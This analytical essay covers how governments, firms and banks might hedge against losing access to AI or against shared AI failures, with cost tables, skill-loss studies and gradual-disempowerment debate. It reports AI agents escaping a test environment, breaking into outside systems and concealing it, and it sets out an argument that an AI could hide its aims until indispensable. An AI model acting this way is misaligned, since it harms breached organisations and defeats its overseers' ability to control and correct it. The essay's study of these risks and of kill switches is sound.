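Users of a hosted model have nothing in reserve if their access is cut off. A government or firm can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines. Unlike a stockpile of gas, the copy never runs out, but it becomes outdated as newer models appear.

The copy also needs computers to run on. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers or the cloud. A ministry that rents those servers from an American cloud company could still lose access to them, even if it has its own copy of the model. The ministry also needs staff who have tested the model on its real work before an emergency. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that leaving American suppliers is hard, often by design, even when an open model is good enough.

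The country of origin still matters for an open-weight model, but less than for a hosted one. A European firm can keep using a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 if relations with China deteriorate, but it can't be sure of getting the next version. It must also consider whether the developers built in hidden weaknesses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newest American model is worth 100 to an office, the previous one 90, a good open-weight model 80, and working without AI 40. The table shows the loss from two kinds of cut-off.

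| What the office loses access to | No preparation | Open-weight model ready | Equally good European frontier model ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest American model only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All American models | 60 | 20 | 0 |

In June an open-weight model would have been useless to this office, because an older American model was better, but in a complete cut-off it would prevent two thirds of the loss. The June experience is therefore a poor guide to the value of this hedge, and an office that relied on that experience would spend nothing on an open-weight model.

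Many firms choose open-weight models because they are cheaper, so rising use of these models would not by itself show that firms were hedging. Counts of requests to online services would also miss firms that run a model on their own machines, which are the best protected against a cut-off.

### Whether Europe needs frontier models

The table also explains much of the disagreement about European frontier models. Moving from no preparation to an open-weight model saves 40 in a complete cut-off, and moving from there to a European frontier model saves another 20 but costs far more. Wachter argues for smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity. She doubts that closing a gap of only a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race with American companies. Warner thinks full independence would be prohibitively expensive and that Europe should control a few strategically important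 parts of the AI supply chain.

This reasoning works for tasks such as drafting letters, where an office with a model worth 80 gets 80 whatever others use, but it works badly for cyber defence. If an attacker's model can find weaknesses that the defender's can't, a small gap in capability may determine whether the attack succeeds. That is why Mythos 5 mattered so much more to ENISA than Fable 5 did to most offices. After the cut-off, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a similar argument about drones and other weapons.

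Kaltheuner and Saari argue against the cheaper alternative of leaving frontier models to others and having Europe earn its money from applications. The companies that supply the models are moving into applications too. Weeks before the cut-off, Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with start-ups built on Claude. European firms would take the risk of finding out what customers want, and their suppliers could then copy the successful products. But Kaltheuner and Saari doubt that more supply and more demand will end Europe's dependence, because its AI firms rely on American companies for cloud services and investment as well as for models.

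Lack of customers may be as serious an obstacle as lack of money. Van Lanschot said in November that Europe's companies "don't ask for subsidies, they ask for customers". Mistral needs buyers who will accept a somewhat weaker model so that it can earn enough to improve. Public procurement helped Chinese suppliers in this way. The Act's strong standards would guarantee such buyers for only about a tenth of cloud contracts. The draft lists frontier AI among the research goals it would support, but listing it does not fund the training of a frontier model.

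For most public services, Europe could get much of the protection it needs by running tested open-weight models on computers it controls. The case for a European frontier model is strongest in defence and cybersecurity, but it depends on whether Europe could keep up with the frontier each year, because a model that falls behind loses its advantage over free open-weight models.

### When the Pentagon dropped the same supplier

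Four months before the export controls, the American government itself decided to stop depending on Anthropic. In 2024 the company had been the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. In contract talks, it asked to bar the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk".

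If a military relies on one company's model, the company may forbid a use the military considers necessary. The Pentagon was trying to protect its freedom of action in that limited sense. Anthropic had not withdrawn the service, but it had refused terms the Pentagon wanted, so the Pentagon's step was closer to a level 2 reaction than to a hedge in advance.

The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had other suppliers. In July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. By May 2026 it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems, as Harris and Cho report. The president still gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. European customers got no notice of the June cut-off and had no domestic supplier of similar quality.

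The February measures went well beyond replacing a supplier. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some defence contractors quickly stopped using Claude, while others waited to see how the dispute would end. Threatening a company's other customers in a dispute over its terms fits the definition of economic coercion much better than the June order does.

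In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one of the government's risk designations of Anthropic, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, which lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Anthropic could challenge its government in court, whereas the European customers who lost Fable 5 in June had to wait for the US government to reverse its decision.

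## Whether people would reduce their dependence on AI itself

When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, it turned to other companies' models. It no longer had to accept Anthropic's terms, but its staff relied on AI as much as before. Any customer who distrusts a supplier, or that supplier's government, can also hedge by switching. Switching gives no protection, however, if AI systems from different companies share a fault, or if they all tend to pursue aims their developers did not intend. In those cases, the substitutes are trained people, older software and practice in running the service without AI.

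### Why a second AI supplier may not help

Several AI companies had the same kind of failure in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, a report by Czech public television's ČT24, says that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Google has confirmed that one of its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. ČT24's *OpenAI kvůli bezpečnosti zpomalí vývoj* reports that a Meta model attacked another organisation's system during safety tests.

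OpenAI's models had fewer safeguards in the tests than in its public products, so the incidents don't show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do this. But a company that had switched from one of these four suppliers to another would still have been exposed to the same kind of failure.

Ordinary mistakes can also spread widely. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that banks sharing a few models and cloud providers may start to act alike and make a downturn worse. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American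 hospitals they examined. Many services returned within hours because engineers knew what had gone wrong and how to undo it. Engineers might take much longer to find and repair a fault in a widely used AI model.

People can keep a fallback without using the technology less. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars). It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. The Navy still uses satellites every day, so the hedge takes little more than teaching time.

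### What a manual fallback costs

Replacing AI in a large service is more expensive. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, says financial firms should have exit strategies for important and risky uses of AI from outside companies. A strategy may rely on another AI supplier or on "the ability to continue providing a given AI-enabled service manually". Only the manual option protects a firm against losing access to AI altogether.

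Suppose a payment company's AI system checks 6,000 suspicious payments a day and costs $1 million a year (all numbers in this example are invented). A trained person can check 60 a day, so doing the work without AI would take 100 reviewers, who would cost $8 million a year in total. Keeping all of them in reserve would cost more than the $7 million the AI saves. A cheaper fallback uses older software to pick out the 1,500 most dangerous payments and keeps 25 reviewers to check them. It costs $2.5 million a year, including maintenance and regular practice.

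If the AI stops, fraud and delayed payments cost the company $1 million a day without the fallback and $0.3 million with it. The company can connect another supplier's AI in 5 days. If it can't trust any supplier's AI, it needs 90 days to hire and train enough people.

| | One supplier's AI fails (5 days) | All suitable AI fails (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the fallback | $5 million | $90 million |
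| Loss with the fallback | $1.5 million | $27 million |
| Yearly chance at which the fallback pays for itself | 71% | 4% |

The fallback is a poor investment against a fault in one supplier's AI, because a second supplier solves that problem within days. Against a shared fault, it is worth having if such a fault is likely to occur more than about once in 25 years. Nobody has the data to estimate that chance well. The 90-day estimate may also be too low, since every payment company would be trying to hire reviewers at once. But reviewers in reserve can check samples of the AI's decisions, and if this saves $1 million of supervision the company would have paid for anyway, the break-even chance falls to 2.4 per cent a year.

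A fallback also makes it easier for people to switch off an AI system they suspect. If managers think there is a one-in-five chance that the system is letting through $3 million of extra fraud a day, leaving it on has an expected cost of $0.6 million a day. Switching it off costs $0.3 million with a fallback and $1 million without one, so only managers with a fallback would switch it off.

Many banks could not switch their AI systems off. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. It appeared in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

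### How skills fade

The payment example assumes that the reviewers stay good at their work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, and the doctors may have been busier or had different patients in the later period, so lost skill may explain only part of the fall.

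New staff may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the rest. AI users who asked for explanations as well as code tended to do better, so the loss depends partly on how people use the tool.

Some employers have already had to bring people back. Ford said it was rehiring hundreds of experienced engineers to solve quality problems that automated systems had failed to fix, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing CNBC. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced more than 40 customer-service workers with a voice bot, then reversed the cuts when calls increased. In a survey by the software company Orgvue, 39 per cent of business leaders had cut staff because of AI, and 55 per cent of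 those leaders, or about a fifth of all surveyed, said it had been a mistake.

These companies were correcting failures they could see every day, so their decisions are poor evidence that people would prepare for a rare loss. The companies could also still find people who knew the work. After ten or twenty years of reliance on AI, few such people may be left to rehire.

### Reasons to expect early preparation

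The dangers of AI have been widely publicized in advance. Anthropic's own researchers have warned that increasingly powerful AI could escape human control, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Homeowners often ignore flood maps until a flood comes, but banks, hospitals and power companies employ people to read such warnings and plan for them.

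The law also requires banks to plan for interruptions. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they must have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. On 7 July 2026 the European Central Bank sent large banks a letter telling them to submit plans against AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October, according to *Bankalarda yapay zekâya sıkı denetim* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Regulators wrote both this letter and the FSB's draft before the Hugging Face attack.

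The FSB's text was weaker than the European law. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the text set no binding standard, and that the FSB said it hadn't designed the practices for risks from frontier models, although some of them would help.

AI companies have made some sacrifices too. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its work and postponed its largest planned training run. In September it stopped training its newest models, after disclosing further unwanted behaviour by agents, including on American government websites. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that more pauses were possible, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. These were sacrifices in a competitive industry, made before any incident had caused reported damage. But OpenAI's own systems had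 already misbehaved, and the pauses affected models in development, so its customers remained just as dependent on the models they already used.

### Reasons to expect delay

Anyone who pays for a fallback is at a competitive disadvantage. The payment company in the example would give up more than a third of its savings from AI, while a rival without a fallback could charge less. S&P Global's *AI and banking* predicts that the financial and competitive positions of the banks it rates will diverge within three to five years as some adopt AI faster, and describes a fear of missing out. The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, lists "reduced competitiveness" among the risks of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

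People benefit from AI every day, but the loss may not come for years. If a shared fault has a 4 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of none in ten years is about two in three. A manager who kept 25 reviewers for that long would have spent $25 million, probably without a fault occurring.

A capable AI system might also have a reason to hide an aim that its users would oppose. If it acted on that aim early, they could switch it off and go back to their old methods, so it would do better to behave well until nobody could manage without it. A government that wants to coerce a state that depends on it has the same reason to wait. This argument assumes a system that can plan over years and conceal its aim throughout, so it is much more speculative than the evidence on skills.

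If the argument is right, a good record provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has such an aim. If a system with that aim had an 80 per cent chance of revealing it within five years, five years without any sign of it would reduce the 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the system were patient enough to have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing it in that time, the 10 per cent would fall only to about 9 per cent.

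The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against the most worrying possibility, that people would get no warning. The Hugging Face attackers reportedly tried to conceal what they had done (the law firm Stewarts, *When AI Goes Rogue*, 2026), but people discovered the attack while it could still do only limited harm. Less capable systems may similarly be discovered before more capable ones learn to wait. People would then get a warning, although from systems less dangerous than the ones they needed to prepare for.

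### Gradual disempowerment

People could also become dependent on AI without any hidden aim or sudden failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI could steadily weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers.
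2. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.
3. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to resist. AI may also give governments more influence over culture, for example, which could make it harder for citizens to organise.

For instance, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be permanent and might end in human extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

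Growing dependence on AI would be unusually hard to hedge against. Coercion by a foreign government involves a threat or cut-off at an identifiable time, whereas each step toward dependence on AI is a voluntary and probably useful replacement of human work. The people who would need to object also lose influence as the danger grows.

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with harmful aims). It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish or incompetent, and raises the question of whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. Another critic, in the discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, also considers concentration of power more likely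 than the complete disempowerment of humanity, but accepts that some present safeguards would be hard to regain once lost.

Some critics expect that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask which institutions were likely to leave them powerless. Others reply that organisations deploy most AI, and their aims can differ from those of the people in them. An organisation that waited for people to deliberate could also lose to one whose AI decided in seconds.

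*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. OpenAI's pauses show that progress can be interrupted, though so far only briefly and at one company.

The disagreement matters more for a whole society than for a payment company. A company that can rehire reviewers in 90 days can deal with problems as they emerge, but a society can do so only if its members still have the skills, income and political influence to change course. The critics' case for waiting is therefore strongest while people still do much of the work, and it weakens as AI replaces more of them.

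### What people did after the incidents

In November Reuters interviewed banking and industry sources about their response to the attack on Hugging Face. According to the report, carried by Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, no bank had suffered such an incident, but several had set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Banks were also restricting what their agents could access and how long they could run, keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and reviewing kill switches.

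One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, and one source said the attack had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. These are the best signs of real fallbacks and reduced use, but each comes from one anonymous person. The report also doesn't say whether people or other software would do the backup work.

| Group | Main response | Did it reduce AI use or add a fallback? |
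|---|---|---|
| American banks | Tighter limits, monitoring and kill-switch reviews | Some of both, by single-source accounts |
| Insurers | Clearer policy wording and some exclusions | Not directly |
| American bank regulators | Questions about control and shutdown | No requirement yet |
| European bank regulators | Demands for better recovery plans | Technical fallbacks |
| OpenAI | Pauses in training | Neither for customers |
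| American government | Exchange of risk information with China | Neither |

American regulators asked banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, but as of October had not told banks what to do. British regulators encouraged the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, an expensive backup system that is independent of a bank's main computers. The European Central Bank wanted banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. These measures protect well against a cyberattack, but they don't preserve employees' ability to do the work themselves, and a restored computer could run the same faulty AI.

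The FSB strengthened its guidance on agents in October by asking firms to define when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents "do not reason like humans", according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A month later, a source told Reuters that banks were treating agents more like employees, giving each defined credentials and permissions. Both approaches add supervision, which helps only if the supervisors still understand the work.

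Insurers began preparing before July. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but they fear a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. A second AI supplier might not prevent this kind of shared failure.

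Accounts of what insurers did next seem to conflict. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it. Her company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem. In August, Business Standard's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies. In December, Stewarts still found that few cyber policies excluded attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

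This is partly because the exclusions AI Central describes are in general liability policies, while the other two accounts are about cyber policies. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) had already found "absolute AI exclusion" clauses in some standard policies in March. An exclusion hedges only the insurer's risk. It gives customers a reason to rely less on AI if they know about it, and Hinton's headline suggests that most don't.

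The available business figures show little sign of a general retreat from AI. PYMNTS reported in an October headline that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen 45 per cent before a planned stock-market listing. Quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and some of that growth may have come before the incidents. PYMNTS also found in its own research that 95 per cent of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. Neither figure measures whether customers became more careful about what they let agents do. But if many had sharply reduced their use, revenue would probably not have grown so fast.

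### Who would act, and on what warning

For a single bank, directors and regulators can do the planning that governments do in trade, because they know which services matter and can require tests. A country has no similar planner for its dependence on AI as a whole. A health ministry may decide how many doctors to train, but few governments decide how many should stay able to diagnose patients without AI. Governments could pay to maintain such skills, as Lithuania paid for its gas terminal with a levy on users. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that depend on AI profits for revenue will have less reason to do so.

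American banks hedged in advance, and earlier than most governments did in the trade cases. They tightened their controls at trigger level 1, after agents had attacked others. Another user's bad experience should also be more informative with AI. Gazprom could treat Ukraine badly and Germany well, but thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, and a fault in one copy probably exists in the others.

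But people usually prepare for the kind of danger they have just seen. The break-ins showed that agents could exceed their authority, and banks responded mainly with limits and monitoring. A long failure in which no other AI could take over would demonstrate dependence, but nothing close to that happened in 2026. Even the June cut-off left many other models available. People may therefore keep adding controls to AI systems while steadily losing the ability to replace them.

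Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long it takes to prepare a human substitute. Three months would be enough for the payment company in the example, but far too short for a hospital that had stopped training doctors to read scans unaided, since a specialist needs a decade or more of education. The hospital's existing doctors are a kind of shrinking stockpile. If 20 can work without AI today, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and every replacement has always used AI, fewer than 10 will be left after seven years.

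The skill of reading scans without AI is easiest to preserve while experienced doctors are still there to teach it. A hospital could reserve some scans each week for unaided reading and compare the results with the AI's, which would maintain the skill and check the system. This would be slower than letting the AI read everything, and the hospital would have to accept the delay before any failure had shown that the practice was necessary.
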